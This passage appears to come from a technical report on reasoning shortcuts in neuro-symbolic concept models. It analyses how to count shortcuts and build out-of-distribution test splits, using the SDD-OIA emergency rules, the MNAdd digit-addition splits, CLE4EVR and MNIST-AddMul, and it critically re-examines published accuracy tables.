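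The large counts may not hold for the full datasets. For the tasks that do not involve handwritten digits, the constraints came from between two and eight synthetic examples, and the Kandinsky task used 8 concepts instead of 18. More training data can only remove maps, so a count of zero would carry over to the full dataset, but a count of thousands might shrink. The entries "at least 10,000" give neither an upper nor a lower bound for the real BDD-OIA data, because the solver stopped at 10,000 solutions and the real data could rule out some of those. Most of the theory also leaves out maps that are not one-to-one, such as the merging extractor's.

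### Large tasks, and which shortcut training finds

With k bits and a separate reading for each, there are k! × 4^k candidate maps, or about 3.8 trillion for ten bits. Model counters can handle such numbers because they don't visit the maps one at a time, but the requirements can become the bottleneck. Takemura and colleagues point out that the full Kandinsky task has 18 concepts with three values each, which gives about 387 million combinations, and that writing a requirement for each is infeasible. Their own runs all took about half a second or less, but on BDD-OIA the solver stopped after finding 10,000 solutions.

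Marconato and colleagues had already counted the shortcuts for BDD-OIA by hand. They divided the concepts into three groups (going forward or stopping, turning left, and turning right), counted the shortcuts in each, and multiplied the counts to get about 10⁹⁰³. That is too many to check against a split one by one, but a solver can still search for individual shortcuts that the split would miss.

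Models that learn their rules, such as concept bottleneck models, have more shortcuts, so a count that holds the rules fixed is too low for them. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the counting software to these models by counting pairs of a concept map and a learned rule that together produce the right labels. The hardest cases needed approximate counting, even on digit tasks limited to a smaller range of digits.

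A count also gives every map the same weight, although training favors some maps over others. In the even-and-odd task, the confusion matrices that Marconato and colleagues published for their best DeepProbLog model and their best Logic Tensor Network show shortcuts that use only three different digits. Only two of the 35 shortcuts do this, one using 2, 4 and 6 and the other using 3, 5 and 7. The continual-learning models, trained on the same even sums, tended to read 4 as 9 and to give every even digit its own value. The task and its 35 shortcuts were the same, so the difference must come from the network, the order of training or the look of the digits, none of which is included in the count.

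Two models are a small sample, but they show why the share of shortcuts that a split exposes is not the probability that it will expose a given model. A split that catches 33 of the 35 shortcuts could miss the two that use three digits. When a split cannot expose every shortcut, the tester should check which ones it misses and give priority to those that merge many concepts or confuse things that look alike.

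## How do you build a split by changing the rules?

The tester keeps the trained extractor and its list of concepts, replaces the rules K with new rules K', and computes every test image's correct label under K'. None of the model is retrained, so any wrong concepts stay unchanged.

The new rules may use only concepts that the extractor already predicts. A rule about sirens would need a siren detector, and if the model then failed, the new detector might be the cause. The tester also needs correct labels, which a short script can compute by applying K' to the test images' concept annotations. If the images have no such annotations, people can answer the new question themselves ("may an ambulance drive on here?"), which takes one judgement per action instead of one per concept.

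In DeepProbLog, changing the rules affects only which concept combinations count towards each label. In the earlier example, the extractor gives an image a probability of 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". Swapping these numbers does not change the probability of "stop" under the ordinary rules. Under a rule that requires a stop only for pedestrians, the probability of "stop" is 0.2, and swapping the numbers raises it to 0.9. A Logic Tensor Network can evaluate the new formula on its concept values in the same way.

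### The ambulance, scene by scene

The ambulance's rule is to stop for pedestrians but not for red lights. The table applies this rule to the merging and swapping extractors and to a third, the overcautious extractor, which outputs "pedestrian" for both pedestrians and red lights and never outputs "red light".

| True scene | Correct label, ordinary car | Correct label, ambulance | Merging extractor | Swapping extractor | Overcautious extractor |
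|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | go | go | go | go | go |
| Pedestrian only | stop | stop | go (wrong) | go (wrong) | stop |
| Red light only | stop | go | go | stop (wrong) | stop (wrong) |
| Both | stop | stop | go (wrong) | stop | stop |

The correct label changes only for a lone red light, but the merging extractor would pass a test built from those scenes alone. All its errors, which are also the dangerous ones, occur in scenes where the correct label is still "stop".

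The ordinary rules allow 26 shortcuts on these four combinations. A lone pedestrian exposes nine of them, a lone red light exposes 18, and a scene with both exposes nine. Together the scenes expose 23. The remaining three detect every pedestrian and misread red lights only when a pedestrian is present. No scene can expose that mistake, because an ambulance ignores red lights.

Counting errors does not show how much harm they would do. *Benchmarks for Reasoning Shortcuts in Neural, Neuro-Symbolic, and Foundation Models* (2024), the first draft of the *rsbench* paper, proposes a measure called severity:

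Sev(α, τ) = E[ L(β_K'(g), β_K'(α(g))) ],

where τ is the new task, L is the cost of giving one label when another is correct, and the average runs over the scenes of the new task. If the four scenes are equally common and every error costs 1, the merging and swapping extractors both have a severity of 0.5 and the overcautious one 0.25. Now let driving at a pedestrian cost 100 and a needless stop cost 1. The severities become 50 for the merging extractor, 25.25 for the swapping one and 0.25 for the overcautious one. The draft also averages severity over all shortcuts with equal weight, because nobody knows beforehand which one a model will learn. That average inherits the weakness of any count that treats all shortcuts as equally likely.

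### SDD-OIA and its emergency rules

SDD-OIA, a dataset in the *rsbench* suite, implements the ambulance example as a test. It is a synthetic counterpart of BDD-OIA and has the same 21 concepts and four actions (forward, stop, left and right), but it replaces dashcam footage with street scenes rendered in Blender, a 3D graphics program. It has 6,820 images for training, 1,464 for validation, 1,464 for ordinary testing and 1,000 for the OOD test.

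The generator works backwards from the answer. It first picks an action, then a few coarse concepts that are enough to justify it, such as an obstacle ahead. Next it adds finer concepts, such as a rider, that don't change the label. Finally it places the objects on a grid laid over a crossroads, at positions the car's camera can see, and renders the image. This order keeps the actions balanced. It also prevents cases where the image doesn't determine the concepts, like the pedestrian hidden behind a lorry.

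The suite's project page gives the emergency rule as two conditions that both begin with "not emergency", but the second should evidently begin with "emergency". As written, the conditions don't restrict an ambulance during an emergency. Outside an emergency, they impose both the ordinary and the alternative rules, which contradict each other at a lone red light. The first draft, in which the dataset was still called miniBOIA, gives both sets of rules in full. In the table, the right turn mirrors the left.

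| Decision | Ordinary rules | Emergency rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if there is | a red light, stop sign, car, person, rider or other obstacle | a car, person, rider or other obstacle |
| Go forward if there is | a green light, traffic to follow or a clear road | no reason to stop |
| A left turn needs | a left lane, a green light for it or traffic to follow left | a left lane |
| A left turn is ruled out by | the lack of a left lane, an obstacle on the left or a solid line on the left | the lack of a left lane or an obstacle on the left |

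The ordinary rules themselves conflict when the light is red and the road is clear. A clear road means "forward", a red light means "stop", and "stop" excludes "forward". Any working implementation has to give one action priority, and the calculations below assume it is "stop".

These rules mention 21 concepts, but *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) reports that the decision logic in the public code takes only 20 free inputs. The concept that is not a free input is probably "clear road", because the rules define it as the absence of obstacles, so its value follows from four other concepts.

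The emergency rules use only ten of the 21 concepts (four kinds of obstacle and three concepts for each turn), which limits the shortcuts the split can expose. Under the ordinary rules, any one of six concepts forces a stop, so a model can exchange their names in 6! = 720 ways without changing a single stop. One of these is correct, and the other 719 are shortcuts. The emergency rules separate the four obstacles from the two signals but still allow any exchange within either group, which leaves 4! × 2! = 48 ways, including the correct one. The split therefore misses 47 shortcuts and can expose the other 672. For example, it can expose a model that calls pedestrians "red light", but not one that swaps the names "pedestrian" and "car".

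Under the ordinary rules for a left turn, names can move among the three concepts that permit it and among the three that forbid it, which gives 3! × 3! = 36 ways to assign them. The emergency rules leave four. For the stop and both turns together, the emergency rules reduce the number of ways from 720 × 36 × 36 = 933,120 to 48 × 4 × 4 = 768. The lower count assumes that the split contains the scenes needed to tell the names apart, and both counts leave out shortcuts that merge concepts.

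### Do the scenes change as well?

None of the 21 concepts represents an emergency. In the draft's scenario, the images come from the dashcam of an ambulance with its siren on. The emergency therefore applies to the whole split, and the model cannot detect it from an image. The tester introduces it by replacing the rules. This arrangement is better for testing concepts, because a mistake about whether there is an emergency cannot be confused with a mistake about pedestrians.

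It is less clear whether the 1,000 images also differ from the training images. *rsbench* presents the split as a change in the knowledge. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) describes 1,000 OOD images made by holding out a different set of action combinations, and it applies the ordinary rules to them. Vergari also co-wrote *rsbench*. Both accounts could be right if the images show unfamiliar scenes and the emergency rules give them a second set of labels, but neither paper describes this.

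Another reason to expect different scenes is that the generator chooses the action before the concepts. If it did so under the emergency rules, the scenes for "forward" would include red lights on empty roads, which the ordinary rules count as "stop". The mixture of concepts would then change with the rules, even if the rendering stayed the same.

Anyone who downloads the data can check most of this. Applying both sets of rules to the annotated concepts will show which set reproduces the stored labels, and comparing the concept combinations with those in the training set will show how many are new. If the scenes changed along with the rules, a fall in accuracy may come from unfamiliar images, and the emergency split alone does not provide the controls needed to separate the two causes.

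### Scores from 2024

The draft gives scores for five kinds of model on the ordinary SDD-OIA test. These scores show what each model had learned before any change of rules. Three of the five are the families already introduced. The other two are a plain neural network, which predicts actions from an image without named concepts, and a model based on CLIP, a network pretrained on a very large collection of captioned images. Label F1 is an average over the four actions, and concept F1 over the 21 concepts.

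| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Network | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Plain network | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 |

As on BDD-OIA, models that predict labels well do not tend to predict concepts well. The concept bottleneck model ranks first on concepts and last on labels, while CLIP ranks last on concepts and second on labels. Across the five models, the rank correlation between concept and label performance is −0.9, although five models are too few to establish a trend.

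The average over all 21 concepts is also a poor guide to performance under the emergency rules. A model that labeled every car, person and rider as "other obstacle" would have a concept F1 of zero on three concepts but would still stop correctly in every emergency scene. A model could also raise its average by recognizing green lights, stop signs and solid lines well, which the emergency rules don't use. A fairer comparison would score only the ten relevant concepts and treat the four kinds of obstacle as one.

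The concept bottleneck model is a poor test case because it never learned the task. Its label F1 on the ordinary test is 0.60. A model that answered "yes" to every action would score 0.67 if each action were correct in half of the scenes (precision 0.5, recall 1). The form of the model's final layer, a learned weighted sum for each action, does not by itself explain the failure. Such a layer can represent the stop rule, for example, by giving each reason to stop a weight of 1 and predicting "stop" when the total exceeds 0.5.

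DeepProbLog had a concept F1 of 0.49 and the Logic Tensor Network had 0.46, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. If one of them performed better under the emergency rules, their average concept scores would not explain why.

The models also started from different image networks. According to the draft, DeepProbLog, the Logic Tensor Network and the concept bottleneck model all used ResNet18, a standard image network already trained on other pictures. The plain network was a small convolutional network defined for the task, apparently without earlier training. If the emergency scenes look unfamiliar, earlier training on varied pictures could help a model handle them, whatever the quality of its concepts.

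The plain network averaged 0.93 on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Nine runs near 0.99 and one failed run at about 0.40 would produce both figures. If that happened, the typical plain network solved the ordinary task almost perfectly.

### Scoring a model that has no rules to replace

DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks keep their rules as an explicit formula, so a tester can replace it with another. The plain network has only four outputs, one for each action, and the ordinary rules are implicit in its weights, so a tester can't replace them with K'. The same is true of a CLIP model trained to predict the actions directly.

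Leaving such a network as it is and comparing its answers with the emergency labels is the easiest way to score it, but does not test its concepts. A network that has learned the ordinary task outputs β_K(g), which the tester compares with β_K'(g), and neither expression contains the concept map α. If the four ambulance scenes are equally common, the network scores 75%, because its only error is to stop needlessly at the lone red light. It gets this score however well or badly it distinguishes pedestrians from red lights internally. The merging extractor scores 50% under the new rules, so a network without concepts can beat a neuro-symbolic model on this kind of test by continuing to follow the ordinary driving rules.

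Two other methods do bring K' into the score. A tester can train a separate classifier to read the 21 concepts from the network's internal activity, then apply K' to the classifier's predictions. The result then depends on the classifier as much as on the network. Alternatively, the tester can train a new output layer on examples with emergency labels, but the model then learns the new rules from data, so the experiment tests how well the network can reuse what it has learned in a new task.

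A concept bottleneck model is easier to handle because its concepts are named. The tester can discard the learned final layer and apply K' to the concepts directly, or set that layer's weights by hand. For an emergency stop, each of the four obstacles gets a weight of 1 and everything else gets 0, with a threshold of 0.5. For a left turn, "left lane" gets 1, while "no left lane" and "obstacle on the left" get −2 each, with the same threshold. Both versions require concept outputs close to 0 or 1. If the tester keeps the learned final layer, the model still follows the ordinary rules, and its OOD score has the same defect as the plain network's.

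### How far to trust the TCAV probe

The plain network and CLIP have no concept outputs, so the benchmark gets their concept F1 using TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a technique that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. To find "rider" in a network, one collects images with and without riders, records the activity of one layer for each image, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The direction that separates the two sets' activity is the concept activation vector. The original method then measures how strongly the score for a class responds when the activity moves in that direction. Concept F1 instead uses the classifier's simpler yes-or-no prediction for each test image.

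According to a working comment left in the draft of the benchmark paper, these classifiers had very low accuracy in the last layers of the models, which made it hard to tell whether a concept was present in an image. This is to be expected, because a network that must choose among four actions doesn't need to distinguish riders from cars near its output when both mean "stop". It could recognise riders in an early layer and merge them with cars later.

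A low TCAV score can therefore mean that the network never represented the concept, represented it in another layer, or represented it in a form that a linear classifier could not read. A high score would also be weak evidence, because a network may represent a concept without using it for its answers. The probe also learns from concept annotations, while a DeepProbLog model trained on labels alone learns its concepts without them. So the values of 0.44 and 0.43 measure something different from DeepProbLog's 0.49, and the five concept scores are not directly comparable.

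Without the TCAV scores, the table gives much weaker evidence of a reversal. CLIP's last place for concepts depends on that probe, and the model that ranks last for labels is a concept bottleneck model that had never learned to drive. DeepProbLog and the Logic Tensor Network, the two models best suited to the emergency test, have nearly equal concept scores, so comparing them could not show whether better concepts help a model under new rules.

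### A later run on the same images

The scores in the table date from 2024 and come from models that were small even for that time. In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, on SDD-OIA. Their method, VLC, prompts such a model to list the concepts in the image, then passes the list to a logical circuit that applies the rules exactly. They compared VLC with models fine-tuned to output the actions directly, and with Prism, which uses a language model for the reasoning.

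An answer counted as correct only if all four actions were right, a much stricter standard than average F1. Prism scored 15.64% on the ordinary test and 17.08% on the OOD images. The directly fine-tuned model was substantially less accurate on the OOD images than on the ordinary test. Fine-tuning on concept annotations raised VLC's concept accuracy from 0% on both sets to 37.33% on the ordinary test and 31.92% on the OOD images. With that training, VLC had the highest task accuracy on both sets.

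These experiments kept the ordinary rules, so they do not show how the models would do under the emergency rules. The concepts in the best version of VLC also came from annotations, not from labels alone. Even so, the drop of about five points in VLC's concept accuracy suggests that the OOD images are somewhat harder to read than ordinary ones. A model could therefore lose accuracy on them even under the rules it was trained with.

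## How do you build a split from unseen combinations of concepts?

A tester can also keep the rules and change only which concepts appear together. The model trains on some combinations of concept values and is tested on combinations left out of training. Each individual value must still occur in training. If the training images contain no 7s and the model misreads a 7, the tester can't use that error to judge how the model grounded the digits it did learn.

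This design takes less work than writing new rules because one formula labels both the training and test data. It can test any model, including a plain network with no rules to replace. However, it cannot detect shortcuts that fit every combination, such as flipping both bits in the parity task. It works best with an extractor that processes each object separately, as the even-digit task showed.

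### The unseen even pairs

The even-digit task trains on 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8. The five even digits form 15 pairs if order doesn't matter, so 11 pairs are unseen. The five shortcuts read 0, 2 and 4 too high by s, and 6 and 8 too low by s. The table shows what they give for the unseen sums, using s = 5 as an example, where 4 is read as 9.

| Unseen pairs | Error in the sum | Correct answers | Answers with s = 5 |
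|---|---|---|---|
| 0+0, 0+2, 0+4, 2+2, 2+4, 4+4 | 2s too high | 0, 2, 4, 4, 6, 8 | 10, 12, 14, 14, 16, 18 |
| 6+6, 6+8, 8+8 | 2s too low | 12, 14, 16 | 2, 4, 6 |
| 0+8, 2+6 | none | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |

Nine of the 11 pairs expose every shortcut. The other two, 0 + 8 and 2 + 6, expose none.

Reversing a training pair doesn't help either. A network that reads each digit separately gives 6 + 0 the same sum as 0 + 6, even if it misreads the digits, so a split that counts reversed pairs as unseen would include items that can't expose wrongly grounded concepts.

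Pairs of one even and one odd digit make a good test if training forces the model to read odd digits correctly. Suppose the model also learns every sum of two odd digits, including each digit added to itself, which is enough to ensure this. In a mixed pair, the model then reads the odd digit correctly but misreads the even digit by s, so the sum is wrong. Each of the 25 mixed pairs therefore exposes all five shortcuts.

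### Choosing the training pairs

The cancelling errors also suggest how to design such a task for addition. Suppose one network reads every digit separately, and let e(a) be its reading of digit a minus the true value. The model gets a + b right exactly when e(a) + e(b) = 0, so the digits in any training pair it gets right must have opposite errors.

A shortcut therefore remains possible only if some linked group of digits can be divided into two sets so that every training pair in the group takes one digit from each set. For the even digits, the sets are {0, 2, 4} and {6, 8}. A single training pair from within one set, such as 4 + 4 or 0 + 2, would require its digits to have errors that are both equal and opposite, so their errors and those of every digit linked to them would have to be zero.

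A tester can first divide each group of digits into two camps, then train on pairs that cross between the camps and test on pairs from inside each camp. Unseen pairs that cross between the two camps of a group can't expose a shortcut. If 0 and 9 are in the same camp, no shortcut exists for that group, because the model can't read 0 as a lower digit or 9 as a higher one.

### Why random withholding guarantees nothing

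*rsbench* includes data generators that make new OOD splits. The tester edits a configuration file (YAML or JSON, depending on the task) and either lists the combinations to use in training or sets the share of combinations to draw at random. Drawing at random is convenient but often removes the shortcuts that the test is meant to find.

With the even digits, a training set that includes every digit and still permits a shortcut can contain at most seven of the 15 pairs. It reaches seven when two digits occur only with each other and the other three occur in all six of their possible pairs. With all ten digits, the same argument gives a maximum of 37 out of 55 pairs. A common 80/20 split would exceed that maximum by putting 44 pairs in training. If every digit still occurs, correct grounding is then the only solution for a network that reads digits separately. The test therefore cannot expose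 a shortcut, though the model may still misread some test images.

Drawing a very small share for training carries the opposite risk, that some digits may not occur at all. The test can also fail by chance. If it uses a single pair drawn from the 11 unseen even pairs, it has a 2 in 11 chance of not exposing the shortcut. For some rules, such as parity, no draw can expose every shortcut. Parity is the default rule in the suite's MNLogic generator, which shows bits as handwritten zeros and ones.

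When the suite's counting script keeps only a fraction of the combinations, it picks its own at random, so its count applies to a dataset only if the dataset contains the same combinations. It is safer to generate the dataset first, list the combinations in it, and run the count on that list.

### Three splits for digit addition

Three published splits use pairs of handwritten digits. Marconato and colleagues made MNAdd-Shortcut for their continual-learning experiments. Its first task contains the four sums of even digits, and its second contains all sums of two odd digits. The other two splits are ready-made datasets in *rsbench*. MNAdd-EvenOdd is the even-and-odd task from the counting examples, and its sums of odd digits are 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9. MNAdd-Half uses only the digits 0 to 4 and trains on 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4.

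In the table, 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 are two different pairs, and both orders of a training pair count as seen. The last two columns are based on the assumption that all unseen pairs are equally common in the test. The sizes of the two *rsbench* splits fit this assumption, since each works out to exactly 60 items per unseen pair.

| Split | Pairs in training | Unseen pairs | OOD items | Score of a shortcut model | Best constant answer |
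|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-Shortcut | 33 of 100 | 67 | 4,000 | 6.0% | 14.9% (always 9) |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | 16 of 100 | 84 | 5,040 | 9.5%, 25% or 40.5% | 11.9% (always 9) |
| MNAdd-Half | 7 of 25 | 18 | 1,080 | 5.6% | 27.8% (always 4) |

On MNAdd-Shortcut and MNAdd-Half, a model with a shortcut scores lower than a program that always gives the same number. A model that was guessing would not usually score that low, so such a score suggests a shortcut.

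MNAdd-EvenOdd has three possible scores because a model can misground even and odd digits independently. Let u be the error on odd digits, where the camps are {1, 3} and {5, 7, 9}. Both s and u can be any integer from 0 to 5, which gives the 35 shortcuts already counted. The single pair 0 + 1 exposes all of them, because its predicted sum is too high by s + u, which is zero only when the grounding is correct.

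The overall score depends on which shortcut the model has learned. For 20 of the 35 shortcuts, s and u are different and nonzero, and the model gets only eight of the 84 unseen pairs right. These 20 include the two shortcuts that use just three different digits, which matched the published confusion matrices. With another ten shortcuts, the model misreads only the even digits or only the odd ones, and gets 21 pairs right.

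The remaining five have s equal to u. They misread every digit, but the errors cancel in 26 of the 50 mixed pairs, and the model gets 34 of the 84 pairs right (40.5%). That score looks like partial success, so a tester should also report the score on pairs such as 0 + 1, where the errors cannot cancel.

These predictions can be checked against published results for MNAdd-Half. A model that learns any of this task's shortcuts classifies 0 and 1 correctly but misclassifies 2, 3 and 4, and it gets only one unseen pair right, 1 + 1. Zeros and ones make up 6 of the 14 digits in the training pairs and 14 of the 36 in the unseen pairs, so its concept accuracy should be 43% on the ordinary test and 39% on the OOD test.

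Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and a model trained with the semantic loss on this split. All three reached at least 90% label accuracy on the ordinary test but barely above zero on the OOD test. Their concept accuracy was about 43% on the ordinary test and about 40% on the OOD test.

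Marconato and colleagues measured the gap between each model's confidence in its labels and its accuracy, and found OOD values from 0.92 to 0.95. These values are also consistent with a model that is always certain and gets one pair in 18 right, which would have a gap of 0.94. Marconato and colleagues describe 0 as the only digit whose meaning the training data determine, but once 0 is determined, the sum 0 + 1 = 1 determines 1 too.

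These splits are unfair to models that learn their final layer. The training sums in MNAdd-EvenOdd are 6, 10 and 12, and only seven of the 84 unseen pairs have one of those sums. A concept bottleneck model that gives only answers that appeared in training can score at most 8.3% on the unseen pairs, even if it classifies every digit correctly. In MNAdd-Shortcut, every training sum is even, while all 50 mixed pairs have odd sums. To test such a model's concepts, the tester should replace its learned final layer with ordinary addition.

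### Replaying labels and replaying concepts

Marconato and colleagues used MNAdd-Shortcut to study what happens to a model's concepts when it learns the even sums first and then the odd sums. A neural network that moves on to a new task tends to forget the old one. A standard remedy is replay, in which training continues on some saved examples from the old task. Dark experience replay (DER) also stores the earlier model's label outputs for those examples and trains the new model to reproduce them.

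Replaying labels does not protect concepts. If the stored example is 4 + 6 = 10, a model that now reads the digits as 9 and 1 still reproduces the stored answer. The paper's alternative, COOL (concept-level continual learning), therefore also stores the probabilities that the earlier model assigned to each concept. For each stored example it adds the penalty

α · KL(p(C | x) ‖ q) − β · log p(y | x; K),

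where p(C | x) is the current model's distribution over concepts for image x, q is the stored one, and KL measures how far apart the two are. The second term is ordinary replay of the label y, and α and β set the weight of each term. If the current model reads 4 + 6 as 9 + 1, the second term doesn't change but the first one grows.

COOL can preserve good concepts only if the model has already learned them, so the experiments also gave the models true concept values for a small part of the training data. At 1%, that meant about 30 annotated examples per task. All the models used DeepProbLog and could store up to 1,000 old examples. The label and concept columns below show average accuracy on the ordinary tests of both tasks, measured after the second task.

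| Annotated examples | Method | Labels | Concepts | OOD labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DER | 41.4% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| None | COOL | 38.8% | 24.1% | 4.9% |
| 1% | DER | 76.2% | 49.3% | 7.3% |
| 1% | COOL | 67.9% | 77.7% | 53.2% |
| 10% | DER | 77.5% | 49.5% | 6.8% |
| 10% | COOL | 70.7% | 80.2% | 57.1% |

With 1% annotation, DER beats COOL by about 8 points on ordinary labels but trails it by about 46 on the OOD test. Anyone who chose between the methods by ordinary accuracy would pick the one with worse concepts. Without annotations, COOL does no better than DER on the OOD test, so its gain comes from combining annotations with concept replay.

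At 1%, DER scores much like a model that has learned a shortcut. A model that reads all odd digits correctly and all even digits wrongly would have a concept accuracy of 50% and an OOD accuracy of 6%, and DER has 49.3% and 7.3%. But a model with a complete shortcut would also get every ordinary sum right, and DER gets only 76.2%. If DER gets almost all sums of odd digits right, it gets only about half the sums of even digits right, so it has probably forgotten part of the first task as well.

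A model trained without replay scored 12.9% on the OOD test, higher than DER. Its concept accuracy was practically the same, at 49.2%, and its label accuracy was lower, at 57.5%. Always answering 9 would score 14.9% on the OOD test, more than either model, so the difference between their scores is not evidence of better concepts.

COOL also makes many OOD errors, with an accuracy of 53.2%. If it too classifies nearly all odd digits correctly, its average of 77.7% implies that it classifies only about 57% of even digits correctly. Independent errors at that rate would give an OOD accuracy of about 50%, close to the observed score. Frequently misclassifying even digits could therefore explain nearly all of COOL's remaining errors without a consistent wrong map.

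### CLE4EVR, where every answer is "different"

The same paper introduced CLE4EVR, in which each image shows two rendered objects. The model must decide whether they have the same colour, the same shape, both or neither. Ten colours and ten shapes are divided among five tasks with no overlap. For example, the first task has red and grey spheres and cubes, and the last has orange and pink diamonds and star prisms. The OOD test has 300 images that pair objects in ways no task does, such as a red object from the first task with a pink diamond from the last.

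With 1% annotation, about 12 examples per task, the two methods scored as follows.

| Method | Labels | Concepts | OOD labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 73.3% | 19.1% | 24.9% |
| COOL | 83.2% | 85.9% | 91.1% |

The split exposes models that give several colours or shapes the same name. Each task requires the model to tell apart only two colours and two shapes, so it can solve all five tasks with two colour names and two shape names. Two colours from different tasks then get different names half the time, and so do two shapes. Such a model would correctly answer "different" for both properties on a quarter of the OOD images, which is almost exactly DER's score. If the names it reuses are the correct ones for the last task, it also names two of the ten colours and two of the ten shapes correctly, for a concept accuracy of 20%, close to DER's 19.1%.

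The OOD score is much weaker evidence that a model's concepts are good. In all 300 images the objects differ in both colour and shape, so the correct answer is always "different". A program that always gives this answer scores 100%, nine points more than COOL. An extractor that picked each object's colour and shape at random, from ten of each, would score about 81%, because two random picks differ nine times out of ten for colour and nine times out of ten for shape. Any fault that makes objects look less alike to the model raises the score.

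The images also pass through an object detector before reaching the extractor, and the evaluation counts an image as wrong if the detector finds fewer than two objects. Marconato and colleagues trained the detector on the first task only and then froze it. Three methods reached a ceiling of about 85% on the ordinary test in their best settings, which suggests a common cause, probably the detector. Some of COOL's missing nine points on the OOD test may therefore be unrelated to concepts.

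Adding images with other answers would penalise a model that always answers "different". For example, a red cube beside a red diamond is also an unseen combination, and its correct answer is "same colour, different shape". This image can't expose merged colours if the extractor reads both objects in the same way. The tester should also report accuracy separately for each answer, so that a large number of "different" images can't hide failures on the rest.

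Other images would not expose a model that consistently renames colours. Suppose it calls red objects "blue" and blue objects "red". Two objects still get the same name exactly when they have the same colour, so the model answers every question about sameness correctly in every possible scene. The same is true of any renaming that keeps all ten colours distinct, and of any such renaming of shapes. There are therefore (10!)², or about 13 trillion, such ways to name the colours and shapes, and only one is correct.

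Marconato and colleagues calculate that a model needs to see at least one example of each of the 45 possible pairs of different shapes to learn that all ten shapes are distinct. Even then, it may swap their names. The five tasks supply five of those pairs. An OOD test can cover the other 40, but it can detect swapped names only if its rule mentions a particular colour or shape, such as "is either object red?". COOL's concept accuracy of 85.9%, measured against annotations, suggests that its names are mostly right.

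The version of CLE4EVR in *rsbench* has a single yes-or-no label, by default whether two objects share both colour and shape. This rule also lets a model swap the roles of colour and shape. It makes merging harder to detect when a scene's two objects differ in both properties, because the answer is wrong only if the model merges both the colours and the shapes. The model with two colour names and two shape names, which scores 25% on the 2023 split, would score 75% on the same images under the new label. To expose merged colours under this rule, the tester needs scenes whose objects have the same shape but different colours.

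## How do you build a split by reusing learned concepts in a new task?

A model can fail on new combinations of concepts simply because it has never seen such images. To rule out this cause, a tester can keep the familiar images and ask for a different label. For example, the tester can ask a model that has learned to add pairs of digits to multiply the same pairs.

The tester trains the model on the old task and then freezes the extractor's weights. Next, the tester writes rules that derive the new label from the same concepts and applies them to the extractor's output on ordinary test images. The model gets no training on the new task. The ambulance test worked in much the same way, but it kept the old set of actions, whereas this test uses a new kind of label.

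In DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, the tester can replace the old rules with the new ones, as in the ambulance test. A model trained with the semantic loss uses the rules only during training and predicts labels with a learned layer, so the tester must discard that layer and apply the new rules directly to the concepts.

### Multiplying the even digits

In the even-digit task, the model trains on 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8. Each of the task's five shortcuts maps 4 to a different digit from 5 to 9. The table shows the products these shortcuts give when the same four pairs are multiplied.

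| Pair | Correct product | t = 5 | t = 6 | t = 7 | t = 8 | t = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 × 6 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 × 6 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 21 | 16 | 9 |
| 2 × 8 | 16 | 21 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 21 |
| 4 × 8 | 32 | 35 | 36 | 35 | 32 | 27 |

Either 0 × 6 or 2 × 8 alone exposes all five shortcuts. 4 × 6 does not expose t = 6, and 4 × 8 does not expose t = 8. If the four pairs are equally common, those two shortcuts score 25% and the other three score 0%. All five score 100% on sums of the same images, so unfamiliar combinations cannot explain the errors.

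The two misses have the same cause. Two numbers with sum S and difference d have the product (S² − d²)/4. A shortcut leaves the sum of each training pair unchanged, so it preserves the product only if it also preserves the size of the difference. This means the model must either read both digits correctly or swap them. It swaps 4 and 6 when t = 6, and 4 and 8 when t = 8. Swapping 0 and 6, or 2 and 8, would require t = 10, which the model cannot output.

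Any new rule that ignores the order of the digits has this weakness. Subtraction avoids it because swapping the digits reverses the sign of the answer. Asking for the first digit minus the second would catch all five shortcuts on any of the four pairs.

### Training on sums, products or both

Marconato and colleagues built the MNIST-AddMul dataset from the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), the same pairs already used to illustrate counting. They trained models to predict the sums, the products or both. The table gives F1 scores in percent, averaged over ten runs.

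| Trained on | DeepProbLog: labels | DeepProbLog: concepts | Semantic loss: labels | Semantic loss: concepts | Logic Tensor Network: labels | Logic Tensor Network: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 68.1 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 |
| Products | 100.0 | 37.6 | 100.0 | 76.1 | 98.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 |

The semantic-loss model is a clearer example of a shortcut than DeepProbLog. DeepProbLog's concept score of 0.0 on sums is ambiguous evidence, because the model also got many of the sums wrong.

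Training on products allows different shortcuts than training on sums. Since 1 × 3 = 3, the model cannot read 1 as 0, so 0 × 1 = 0 forces it to read 0 correctly. It can still swap 1 and 3, and it can read 2 as anything, because 2 appears only beside 0. Two ways to read 1 and 3 and ten ways to read 2 give 20 maps, 19 of them shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues count eight maps because they allow only four readings of 2, although their network has ten outputs and the shortcut they list for sums reads 3 as 4.

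The learned concepts fit this analysis. In the published confusion matrices for products, the semantic-loss model and the Logic Tensor Network never classify 2 correctly, while DeepProbLog classifies only 0 correctly.

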